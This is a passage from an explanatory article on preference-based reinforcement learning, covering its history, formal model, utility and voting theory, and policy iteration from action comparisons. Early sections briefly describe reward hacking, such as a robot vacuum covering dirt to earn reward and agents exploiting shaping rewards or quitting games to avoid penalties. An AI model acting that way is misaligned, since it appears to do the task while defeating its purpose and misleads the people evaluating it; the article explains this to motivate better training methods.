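# Preference-based reinforcement learning: teaching agents tasks through human comparisons

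## Learning a task from comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by asking someone which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, which a designer has to write beforehand. Preference-based methods replace this reward with the choices of an evaluator (usually a person; papers also say expert, teacher, overseer or labeller), who picks the better of two attempts at a task. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to improve the agent's behaviour.

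Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank the behaviours that a robot demonstrated, while Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared pairs of single actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) provided a formal framework in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, and Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks in 2017. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now common in the training of large language models, back to the two 2011 papers. People often use the two names interchangeably, but Kaufmann and colleagues use "preference-based reinforcement learning" for learning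 from comparisons and rankings, and "RLHF" for learning from these as well as corrections, written comments and other feedback.

### Reinforcement learning in one small task

Suppose a wheeled robot has to find its way out of a maze. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which consists of its position, its heading and the readings of its distance sensors. It can choose from a few *actions*, such as driving forward, reversing, turning left and turning right. Each action leads to a new state, but the same action from the same state can have different results because the wheels slip. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An attempt at the maze lasts from the starting square until the robot gets out or runs out of time. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*.

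In ordinary reinforcement learning, good attempts are distinguished from bad ones by the *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 20 for reaching the exit. If it gets out in 12 steps, its total reward, or *return*, is 20 − 12 = 8. If it needs 30 steps, its return is −10. Many formulations also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The robot tries different actions, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected return.

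### Why rewards are hard to write

Sometimes the environment largely supplies the numerical reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the examples of passengers' waiting time, for a program that controls lifts, and the distance a walking robot covers. In other tasks, a designer has to make up the reward, and small changes to it can produce very different behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) attributes most of the difficulty to four problems.

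One problem with rewards is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be rewarded once all the dirt is gone. If it detects dirt only through a camera, it can earn the same reward by covering the dirt as by removing it.

Reward shaping causes a different problem. A designer often wants the reward to guide the agent as well as define the goal, since the maze robot may wander for a very long time before it finds the exit by chance. So the designer adds 3 points for every step that brings the robot closer to the exit. A step closer now earns 2 points net and a step back loses 1, so a robot that shuttles between two squares gains a point with every round trip. If the time limit is generous, the robot scores higher by putting off leaving. This is a toy example, but Kaufmann and colleagues cite real cases of agents that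 chased intermediate rewards and never achieved the goal, and of agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

An agent should avoid some outcomes no matter what. The natural reward for them is minus infinity, but that breaks the standard algorithms, so someone has to choose a finite number. In one cancer-treatment task, the patient's death carried a reward of −60, a choice that Fürnkranz and colleagues call striking though telling. No medical fact determines that number, but a policy trained with it will, roughly speaking, take a one-in-sixty chance of killing the patient to gain one point of anything else the reward counts.

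The remaining problem is trade-offs between objectives. If the maze robot should be quick but also save its battery, someone has to decide how many extra seconds it may take to save a unit of charge, and quite possibly nobody knows. In practice, the designer tries several values and looks at the resulting policies, and so is already comparing behaviours indirectly.

Comparisons let a designer specify a task without assigning numerical rewards. In robot soccer, an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in. Anyone who knows the game can rank the three, but hardly anyone could justify particular numbers for them. Comparisons spare the designer from choosing arbitrary numbers, shaping the reward and setting exchange rates between objectives. The fourth problem, reward hacking, can remain, because an evaluator who sees only what the vacuum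 cleaner's camera sees will also mistake covered dirt for a clean floor.

### Showing, grading, comparing

A person who cannot write a reward might still be able to demonstrate the task. In imitation learning, the agent copies demonstrations, for instance by learning which action the demonstrator took in each state. This requires someone who can do the task well, and the quality of the demonstrations tends to limit how well the agent performs.

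Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward function that would explain them, which an agent can then train on. Many different rewards may explain the same demonstrations, and people do not always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. The demonstrator also has no way to judge the agent's own attempts, so Wirth and colleagues conclude that the method cannot improve on its demonstrations.

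Learning from demonstrations is closely related to preference-based learning. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier and shorter survey, treat a demonstration as an implicit preference, since the demonstrator prefers that trajectory to all others. Several inverse reinforcement learning algorithms therefore carry over to explicit comparisons. In preference-based learning, however, the agent produces the behaviour, and the person only has to recognise the better of two attempts. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, give the example of swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly write a reward for the swarm or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do.

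With numerical ratings, the agent also does the task itself, and a person grades each attempt, for example from 1 to 10. Comparisons can be derived from grades but not the other way around, so in principle ratings carry more information. Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can convey this extra information reliably. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a grade given in isolation has no reference point, so the person alone must keep the grades consistent.

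*Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, calls comparison the least demanding way to use human expertise, since it takes only a few bits of information. But a choice between two options provides at most one bit, so an agent that learns only from such choices may have to ask for a great many.

### The formal setting

The standard model of a task like the maze is a Markov decision process. It consists of

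- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a distribution μ over starting states;
- a transition function δ(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ;
- a reward function r(s, a).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Wirth and colleagues define a Markov decision process with preferences by replacing the reward function r with ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the evaluator prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. ρ is a probability because evaluators make mistakes and may answer the same query differently on different days. The agent typically does not know ρ and receives only a finite number of answers, each stating which of two trajectories the evaluator preferred.

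Researchers often simplify the problem by ignoring the evaluator's errors or by assuming that every query has a strict winner, which rules out ties and pairs that the evaluator cannot compare.

It remains to say what it means for a policy π to agree with the answers. A policy makes some trajectories likely and others unlikely. The probability that it produces a particular trajectory is a product, with one factor for the start and two for every step:

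Pr_π(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

When the evaluator prefers τ₁ to τ₂, Wirth and colleagues have the policy maximise the difference Pr_π(τ₁) − Pr_π(τ₂), because only requiring Pr_π(τ₁) to exceed Pr_π(τ₂) is too weak. Suppose the maze has a single junction, the wheels never slip, and the robot turns left with probability p. The left-hand route is τ₁ and the right-hand route is τ₂. If the evaluator prefers the left, p = 0.51 meets the weaker requirement, but the robot still takes the worse route 49% of the time. The difference is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is largest at p = 1, when the robot always turns left.

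When answers contradict each other, their differences are added up. Suppose the evaluator chose the left-hand route twice and the right-hand route once. The sum is 2(2p − 1) − (2p − 1) = 2p − 1, so the robot should still always turn left, as the majority of answers favour. Answers can also be weighted. If the dissenting answer counts three times, perhaps because the left-hand route runs along the top of a staircase, the sum becomes 2(2p − 1) − 3(2p − 1) = 1 − 2p, and the robot should always turn right.

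Weights of this kind could keep an agent away from disasters, but every method that Wirth and colleagues surveyed gave all answers the same weight. Under equal weights, the judgement that a living patient is better than a dead one counts no more than the judgement that one route is slightly quicker than another. The survey lists the lack of risk-averse learning among the field's open problems.

Hardly any method maximises this sum directly, because the probabilities depend on δ, which the agent usually does not know.

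### The loop

The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues uses the same cycle as most later work. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The algorithm uses the rankings to estimate how good any given policy is. The robot then searches for a policy that does well on this estimate and demonstrates it, and the cycle repeats until the expert is satisfied. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a single robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. In *APRIL*, the 2012 follow-up, the expert compares each new demonstration only with the best one so far.

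In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe the approach as a hybrid of preference learning, active learning and reinforcement learning. Preference learning uses the evaluator's past answers to predict the answers to new queries. It resembles supervised learning, except that the training examples are comparisons such as "A beats B" instead of correct outputs. Active learning picks the next query. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that does well under the predicted judgements, through trial in the environment.

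Active learning matters because a simulated robot can run attempts all night, while every query takes up a person's attention. APRIL chose queries for what they would teach and needed only a couple of dozen rankings to reach a competent policy on two test problems: the cancer treatment again, and the mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Wirth and colleagues give a similar range, 5 to 40 preferences, for the best methods on small problems like these. In most such tests, the answers come from a synthetic evaluator, a program that knows the true reward. The figures are therefore closer to a lower bound than to a forecast of how many answers a tired person would have to give.

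The parts of the loop also interfere with each other. An evaluator can judge only what the agent has done, so if the robot never leaves the first corridor, no one can say that reaching the exit is better. Each batch of answers also changes the estimate, so the agent's target shifts during training. Some researchers avoid the cycle by running a single pass over a fixed set of trajectories and answers. This is simpler, but the evaluator never sees the behaviour that the training produces.

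### What the evaluator compares

The formal setting uses comparisons between trajectories, but an evaluator can also compare single actions or single states. This choice determines how the work is split between the evaluator and the algorithm.

An action preference is a judgement that action a is better than action b in state s. Such preferences are easy for the algorithm to use, since it only has to pick the most preferred action in each state and generalise to states it has not met. They are harder for the evaluator, who must foresee where each action leads, because judgements about immediate benefit cannot be added up across states and "better" therefore has to mean better in the long run. Fürnkranz and colleagues make this easier by having the agent take each action and then follow a given policy, so that the two outcomes can be compared.

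With state preferences, the evaluator says which of two states is better to be in. They no longer have to compare individual actions, but must still judge what each state will lead to. Short-term judgements are a problem here too, because they don't establish whether one visit to an excellent state outweighs many visits to good ones. To act on state preferences, the agent must also know which action leads to which state.

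Chess shows that preferences between actions and preferences between states are not interchangeable. Commentators annotate moves (from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move) and, with other symbols, positions. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that a brilliant move may be the only one that avoids defeat and still leave the player in a poor position. Definitions of a state preference also differ. For Wirth and Fürnkranz, preferring one state to another means preferring it whatever action the agent takes in either. The larger 2017 survey requires only that the better state offer some action better than any available in the worse one. A position with one winning move and ten blunders can count as the better position under the later definition, but is unlikely to under the earlier one.

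With trajectory preferences, the evaluator watches two whole attempts and says which went better. Wirth and colleagues consider this arguably the least demanding kind of preference to give, since the evaluator can see the outcomes and doesn't have to predict them. It is also the most general kind, because an action in a state is a trajectory one step long. Trajectory preferences are easier for the evaluator but leave the algorithm to work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps made the difference, a problem called *credit assignment*.

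For a fair comparison, trajectories should also start from the same state. If one robot starts next to the exit and another in the far corner, the comparison may reflect luck more than skill. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm in 2017 that could handle trajectories with different starting states. Since then, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the most common approach has been to compare *segments*, short pieces of trajectories. A segment gives the evaluator less context than a full trajectory, but the algorithm has fewer steps to divide the credit among.

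### What the algorithm learns

Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by what they learn. Of the fifteen lines of work in their overview, two learn a policy directly, two learn a preference model and eleven learn a utility function.

Some methods search directly for policies that fit the evaluator's answers, without an intermediate model. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues did this with an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over policies. It draws two policies from the distribution, runs both from the same state, and may ask the evaluator to compare the resulting trajectories. After each answer, it raises the probability of policies whose trajectories tend to be closer to the preferred trajectory than to the rejected one. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, and for many tasks nobody knows a sensible one. The test was also easy because, as Wirth and Fürnkranz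 note, the experimenters generated the expert's answers from a known optimal policy.

Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared policies without using a distance measure. They ran policies in pairs, counted how often the evaluator preferred one policy's trajectory to the other's, and generated new candidates from the winners. The drawback is that each new pair of policies needs fresh comparisons.

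This scheme is closely related to the *dueling bandit* problem, in which a learner tries to find the best of a fixed set of options by repeatedly asking which of two is better. Reinforcement learning is hard because the agent moves through a sequence of states in which one choice affects the next, and a dueling bandit has no such sequence. But if we treat each complete policy as one option, the maze becomes a dueling bandit with an enormous number of options.

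A preference model predicts which of two options the evaluator would prefer. In the work of Cheng, Fürnkranz and their colleagues, the options are actions, and the agent ranks all the actions available in its current state and takes the top one. The researchers present ranking as a compromise between estimating a numerical value for every action, which is more than a good decision requires, and predicting only the best action, which leaves out the runners-up that might also be worth trying.

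A utility function gives each trajectory a number, with higher numbers for preferred behaviour. If it scores each step and adds up the scores, it closely resembles the missing reward and is often called a *reward model*. Utility functions are popular because they can evaluate any new trajectory without another query, and the agent can train on them with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The learned function doesn't have to match the evaluator's own, as long as the same policy comes out best under both. But it is an estimate, and training does not distinguish a high score that the behaviour deserves from one caused by an error in the estimate.

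Wirth and colleagues note that a single-number utility is guaranteed to exist only if the evaluator can compare every pair of trajectories. The comparisons must also be consistent, since no set of numbers can represent a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. People do not always meet these conditions. If one therapy works faster and another spares the patient pain, a doctor may refuse to call either better, and may not accept that they are equally good.

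## What a preference order can decide without a utility function

A doctor who refuses to rank a fast therapy against a painless one may still rank both above a third. An agent could then discard the third without assigning numbers to the therapies. How much more it could decide this way depends on what kind of order the evaluator's answers form and how strongly chance affects the task.

### Kinds of order

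Fürnkranz and colleagues start from a single relation, τ₁ ≽ τ₂, which means that trajectory τ₁ is at least as good as τ₂. It yields three others:

- *strict preference*, τ₁ ≻ τ₂: τ₁ ≽ τ₂ holds but τ₂ ≽ τ₁ does not;
- *indifference*, τ₁ ∼ τ₂: both hold;
- *incomparability*, τ₁ ⊥ τ₂: neither holds.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the evaluator names no winner in either case. Wirth and colleagues define indifference as the absence of a strict preference in either direction, which covers both. Slightly improving one option can distinguish them. If the doctor finds the two therapies equally good and the fast one becomes slightly cheaper, the doctor should now prefer the fast one. If the doctor finds them incomparable, the discount may change nothing, since it doesn't help anyone weigh speed against pain. An algorithm that recorded incomparable therapies as equal would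 wrongly rank the fast one above the painless one after the discount.

A relation is *complete* if it leaves no pair incomparable. It is *transitive* if τ₁ ≽ τ₂ and τ₂ ≽ τ₃ together always imply τ₁ ≽ τ₃. A *partial order* is transitive but may be incomplete, which is typical when an evaluator cares about several things at once and one attempt is quicker while the other saves battery. A *total order* is both transitive and complete. (Strictly, a total order also excludes ties, and a complete, transitive relation with ties is a total preorder.)

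### From an order to numbers

If a relation over a finite set of trajectories is complete and transitive, it has a utility function. One such function, U(τ), counts the trajectories that τ is at least as good as. When τ₁ ≽ τ₂, transitivity makes τ₁ at least as good as every trajectory counted for τ₂, so U(τ₁) ≥ U(τ₂). When τ₁ ≻ τ₂, the count for τ₁ also includes τ₁ itself, which the count for τ₂ does not, so U(τ₁) > U(τ₂). Both conditions are also necessary, because the relation ≥ on numbers is complete and transitive. In the robot soccer example, counting this way gives a throw-in 1, a corner 2 and a goal 3, but 1, 2 and 100 would represent the same order.

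Wirth and colleagues claim that a utility function "always exists provided that there are no incomparable trajectory pairs". This is false as stated, because an evaluator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has compared every pair, yet no utility function can represent those preferences. They may have assumed transitivity, since elsewhere they speak of a total order. But they explain that term as meaning that exactly one of the two strict preferences holds for each pair, which is also true of this evaluator's preferences.

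They also cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for the claim, whose theorem concerns something more demanding. When a robot's wheels slip, a policy doesn't lead to one trajectory. It leads to a *lottery*, a probability distribution over trajectories, and the agent has to choose between lotteries. Let αA + (1 − α)C stand for the lottery that gives A with probability α and C otherwise. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, state the theorem for reinforcement learning. The relation over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and it must meet two further conditions:

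- *Independence* (they call it convexity): A ≽ B exactly when αA + (1 − α)C ≽ αB + (1 − α)C, for every lottery C and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options never changes how they compare.
- *Interpolation*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The preference relation meets all four conditions if and only if some reward function ranks every lottery by expected total reward in the same order as the evaluator. The utilities of trajectories are then unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Differences between them are therefore meaningful, unlike those between the throw-in, the corner and the goal. The reward in this theorem may depend on the whole history so far, so a Markov decision process's reward r(s, a), which depends only on the current state and action, requires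 further assumptions.

Most agents in the survey by Wirth and colleagues maximise expected utility. This relies on all four conditions, but having no incomparable pairs guarantees only one of them.

### The argument for doing without

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need precise degrees of utility to act optimally. There is a sizeable literature on learning from comparisons alone, which Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, survey for the case without sequences of states. Spelled out, the argument runs:

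1. To act, an agent only has to choose one of the options open to it.
2. To choose, it only needs an order of those options.
3. It can predict this order from comparisons.
4. So nobody has to assume a utility function.

One attraction of doing without a utility function is that people do not behave as the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites experimental evidence that people systematically violate one of these conditions, independence. In the best-known kind of violation, described by Maurice Allais in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble on a larger one, but choose the larger prize when both are unlikely.

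The argument is sound for one consistent evaluator and a maze where the wheels never slip. Each deterministic policy then leads to a single trajectory, so the policy with the best trajectory is the best policy. The second premise is stronger than necessary here. As Brandl and Brandt note, a finite set of options always contains one that no other option beats if the strict preferences contain no cycles. The doctor's partial order meets this condition, and the agent may give either of the two undominated therapies.

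When the environment involves chance, the options in the first premise are lotteries over trajectories, but the evaluator in the third premise usually compares individual trajectories. This is a problem for the argument because a ranking of trajectories does not by itself determine a ranking of lotteries.

### Risk

Suppose the maze robot has three possible trajectories. It gets out in 12 steps in A, gets out in 30 in B, and falls down the stairs in C. The evaluator prefers A to B and B to C. A cautious policy always produces B. A bold policy sends the robot along the top of the staircase and produces A or C with equal probability.

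The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0, which gives the bold policy an expected utility of 0.5. The robot should then be cautious if U(B) = 0.9 and bold if U(B) = 0.1. The first value might suit an expensive robot and the second a cheap one with an urgent delivery, but both fit the order A ≻ B ≻ C. Further comparisons of these three trajectories will not settle the choice, since the evaluator has already ranked them all.

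More generally, a policy that produces A with probability p and C otherwise is better than B exactly when p > U(B). So U(B) is the probability at which the evaluator would be indifferent. An evaluator could reveal it by comparing B with lotteries, first an even chance of A or C, then a 75% chance of A, and so on. But queries that show one attempt by each policy don't reveal U(B), because the bold robot, which produces A half the time and C half the time, wins 50% of the comparisons whether U(B) is 0.9 or 0.1.

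In some cases, the order of trajectories is enough to choose between policies. One policy *stochastically dominates* another if, for every trajectory τ, it is at least as likely to produce τ or something better. The dominant policy then has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the order. If the bold route led only to B or C, the cautious policy would dominate it. But the bold policy is more likely to produce A, and the cautious one is more likely to produce at least B, so neither dominates. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that policies are therefore only partially ordered, which leaves the agent with a set of undominated policies.

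They extend dominance to partially ordered trajectories, using a generalisation by William Massey, and here a judgement about risk slips in. Suppose the evaluator wants the robot to be quick and to save battery, but cannot trade one off against the other. Policy P is quick and frugal half the time, and slow and wasteful the other half. Policy Q is either quick and wasteful or slow and frugal, with equal probability. Fürnkranz and colleagues again run one test per trajectory, asking how likely each policy is to produce that trajectory or something at least as good:

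| At least as good as | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| quick and frugal | 1/2 | 0 |
| quick and wasteful | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| slow and frugal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| slow and wasteful | 1 | 1 |

P dominates Q on these tests, although an evaluator who strongly wants to avoid slow and wasteful attempts would surely choose Q. Massey's framework also permits a larger set of tests, including the probability that an attempt is not both slow and wasteful. That probability is 1/2 for P and 1 for Q, so the two policies are incomparable under the larger set. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024), which deals with partially ordered goals for robots, uses several such stochastic orderings.

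### Ranking the lotteries themselves

A defender of the argument can reply that the evaluator should rank lotteries directly. The second premise would then be about the right objects, and the agent still wouldn't need numbers.

A complete and transitive order of lotteries can still leave an agent without an optimal policy, as Colaço Carr and colleagues prove with a small counterexample. An agent acts twice, each time choosing between two actions, say beeping and staying silent, and a coin flip follows each action. The evaluator generally wants as little beeping as possible. But among lotteries in which the attempt is certain to begin with silence and then heads, the evaluator wants as much beeping as possible. At the start, heads is not certain, so the best plan is never to beep. Once the agent has stayed silent and the coin has come up heads, the best plan is to beep, so no policy is best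 at both moments.

A weaker form of independence, called *consistency*, requires that if A ≽ B, then αA + (1 − α)C ≽ αB + (1 − α)C. Mixing in a third lottery may turn a strict preference into a tie but must not reverse it. If the order is complete, transitive and consistent, an optimal policy exists for any task with finitely many observations and actions and a time limit. The agent can find it by working backwards from the last step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but choosing the action that leads to the highest-ranked lottery instead of the highest numerical value.

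Some orders meet these conditions even though no reward function can express them. In one such order, the evaluator ranks every policy that might kill the patient below every policy that cannot, compares the risky policies only by their probability of death, and compares the safe ones by expected utility. This violates interpolation, because no mixture of a cure and a death is as good as a slow recovery. It also violates independence, because mixing the same chance of death into two safe policies makes them equally bad. An agent can still act optimally under this order, and nobody has to invent a figure such as −60 for the patient's death. But most treatments carry some risk of death, and if every available one does, the agent will minimise that risk and ignore everything else.

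Another such order uses a tie-breaker. The robot maximises its chance of leaving the maze and considers battery charge only when two policies give it exactly the same chance. No exchange rate between the chance of leaving and battery charge can reproduce this order.

I think these examples support the argument most strongly, because they show that the optimal action may not be the one that maximizes expected reward. But they also make the third premise much harder to satisfy, because there are infinitely many lotteries over even three trajectories, and an evaluator who watches one attempt cannot see how likely it was.

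### Policies that beat one another in a circle

Most methods avoid lotteries by counting wins. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) calls this rule *probabilistic dominance*. Policy π is at least as good as π′ if π's trajectory is at least as likely to beat π′'s as to lose to it. The rule needs no utility function and can compare any two policies.

However, it can also produce circles. Take nine trajectories, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies that each draw evenly from three of them:

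- X draws from {2, 4, 9};
- Y draws from {1, 6, 8};
- Z draws from {3, 5, 7}.

Drawing one trajectory each from X and Y gives nine equally likely pairs. Trajectory 9 beats all three of Y's, while trajectories 2 and 4 each beat only trajectory 1, so X wins with probability 5/9. Y beats Z with the same probability, because 8 beats all three of Z's trajectories and 6 beats two. Z also beats X with probability 5/9, since 7 and 5 each beat two of X's trajectories and 3 beats one. There is therefore no best policy, although the evaluator has ranked all nine trajectories without a tie or a contradiction.

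This is known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, and four ranked outcomes are enough to produce it. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, lottery A always gives the third-best outcome, lottery B gives a 2/5 chance of the best and a 3/5 chance of the worst, and lottery C gives a 3/5 chance of the second-best and a 2/5 chance of the worst. A beats B, B beats C (by 10/25 to 9/25, with ties in the remaining cases), and C beats A.

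A training loop that replaces its current policy whenever a new one wins more than half the comparisons could go from X to Z, from Z to Y and from Y back to X, even though every replacement would pass that test.

A utility function would remove the cycle, but each of the three policies is best under some utility function that fits the ranking. If only trajectory 9 counts as a success, X is best because the others never succeed. If trajectories 6 and above count, Y succeeds two times in three and the others one time in three. If trajectories 3 and above count, Z always succeeds and the others fail one time in three. Adding a tiny bonus that rises with rank would keep the trajectories strictly ordered without changing which policy is best in each case. If the ranks themselves are the utilities, all three policies average 5 and tie.

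Some theorists deny that circular preferences are a defect. The usual objection to such preferences is the money pump, in which someone pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up with the original option and less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that a person who could choose any mixture of the options would pick the most preferred mixture and have no reason to swap. They also cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, who found significant evidence that people compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better outcome. The reply seems right for an agent that can choose among all mixtures at once, but it doesn't help a training loop that compares only two policies at a time.

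### When evaluators disagree

Preferences can be circular even in a deterministic environment if the comparisons come from several people. Suppose one evaluator ranks three trajectories a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A utility function can represent each evaluator's ranking but not the majority's circular preferences. This result, known as Condorcet's paradox, undermines the third premise because these evaluators' pooled comparisons contain no order to predict.

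Such circles can leave no option that beats all others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, report that this happens regularly in practice, and they expect it to happen more often when an agent chooses from a large and varied set of policies. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) found no such option in the MSLR-WEB10k data, a standard collection for research on web search.

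A better way of combining the rankings cannot remove the problem entirely either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet three conditions at once: it always produces a complete and transitive group ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, and it compares two options only by how people rank those two.

### Rules for picking a winner

Several rules can select a policy, or a mixture of policies, from comparisons alone. Let P(i, j) be the probability that the evaluator prefers policy i's trajectory to policy j's, counting ties as half and setting P(i, i) = 1/2. With several evaluators, P(i, j) can be the share who prefer i.

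- A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other, so P(i, j) > 1/2 for all j ≠ i.
- The *Borda score* of an option is its average probability of winning against the others. With K options, b(i) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ P(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i. The highest score wins.
- A *Copeland winner* is an option that beats the largest number of others.
- A *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities w(i), adding up to 1, for which Σ w(i) · P(i, j) ≥ 1/2 for every j. If the agent draws a policy with these probabilities at the start of each attempt and follows it to the end, no single policy beats it more than half the time.

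The middle column shows the rules' results for the example with nine trajectories. The last column shows their results after adding an exact copy of Y to the options.

| Rule | X, Y and Z | With a copy of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | no winner | no winner |
| Borda | all tie at 1/2 | X wins with 14/27 |
| Copeland | all tie with one win each | X wins with two wins |
| von Neumann | 1/3 each | X and Z 1/3 each, Y and its copy share 1/3 |

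The Condorcet rule replaces the utility function with the assumption that a winner exists. *Weak stochastic transitivity* guarantees a winner, up to ties. It requires that if i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. As *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) points out, transitivity is a stronger assumption than the existence of a winner. X, Y and Z violate both assumptions.

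A Borda winner always exists, though it may be tied, but the Borda rule reintroduces a utility function. Suppose a policy plays against an opponent drawn uniformly from X, Y and Z. Including the policy itself among the opponents doesn't change the order of the scores. The opponent is then equally likely to produce any of the nine trajectories. A trajectory of rank k beats k − 1 of them and ties with one, so it scores (k − ½)/9. The policy's score is the average of its trajectories' scores, which is an expected utility with equal steps between ranks. Those equal steps come from the trajectories that the competing policies produce, not from the evaluator. Adding a second copy of Y changes the steps, because trajectories 1, 6 and 8 then count twice.

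Dudík and colleagues regard this sensitivity to copies as a serious drawback of both Borda and Copeland, since a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. Copies do not affect the von Neumann winner, which also always exists. Its existence follows from a game in which two players each choose a policy, possibly at random, and the player with the preferred trajectory wins. The game is symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage under best play, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against any opponent.

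Brandl and Brandt start from Arrow's problem and reach the same kind of mixture, which voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*. They give up transitivity and allow mixtures of options. Given continuity, convexity and at least five options, exactly one rule then treats everyone equally and meets Arrow's other conditions, and its best choices are maximal lotteries. But they prove that this works only if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome, no matter how much better it is. So they replace the utility function with the assumption that strength of preference doesn't matter.

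The rules can disagree even when a Condorcet winner exists. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* describes an option c that beats every other with probability 0.51. Suppose there are two others, a and b, and a beats b with probability 0.99. Then c is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.51, but a has a Borda score of (0.49 + 0.99)/2 = 0.74. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score under *strong stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then P(i, k) is at least as large as both P(i, j) and P(j, k). The example violates it because c would have to beat b with probability 0.99 or more.

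*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) measured how often the rules agree across a collection of preference matrices. The Copeland winners overlapped with the options in the von Neumann mixture in 99.94% of the matrices, and the Borda winners did in 77.66%. A mixture can include many options, which makes overlap a lenient standard, so the choice between Borda and the other two probably matters more often than these figures suggest.

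With only two policies, all four rules choose the one that wins more than half the comparisons. If a new treatment works faster than the old one in 51% of cases and kills the patient in the other 49%, they all choose the new treatment.

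## Agents that act on predicted rankings

The rules for picking a winner apply to single actions as well as whole policies. In *preference-based policy iteration* (Cheng et al.; Fürnkranz et al.), an agent predicts how each pair of available actions would compare in its current state and combines the predictions into a ranking.

### Changing one action at a time

Since the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, Cheng and colleagues define action a as better than action b in state s, under the current policy π, if

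P(τ_a ≻ τ_b) > P(τ_b ≻ τ_a),

where τ_a is the trajectory that results from taking a in s and following π from then on.

The algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a sample of states.
2. In every sampled state, try each available action and then follow the current policy. Do this several times per action, because chance affects the outcome. Each simulated attempt is a *roll-out*.
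3. Compare the roll-outs for every pair of actions. If a statistical test shows that a does better than b, record "a beats b in state s". Otherwise, record nothing for that pair.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier on the recorded comparisons. It takes a state and predicts the probability that one action beats the other.
5. Form a new policy. In any state, it combines the classifiers' predictions into a ranking of the actions and takes the top one.

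The loop ends when the policy stops changing or after a fixed number of rounds. Each round begins with an empty set of comparisons, because the old ones were based on the agent following a policy it has since replaced.

Several rounds are necessary because a good action can look useless when the policy chooses the later actions badly. If the mountain car reverses to gain speed but the current policy then fails to accelerate, the roll-outs show no benefit. Once the policy has learned to accelerate downhill, the comparisons start to favor reversing.

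With numerical rewards and exact estimates, switching to a better action in every state never makes the policy worse. Fürnkranz and colleagues don't have this guarantee for preferences, and they leave open which preference relations allow an agent to reconstruct the best policy from comparisons of single actions.

### From predictions to a ranking

*Label ranking* means learning to order a fixed set of labels for each new situation. Here the labels are the available actions, and the situation is the state. With one classifier per pair of actions, k actions require k(k − 1)/2 classifiers.

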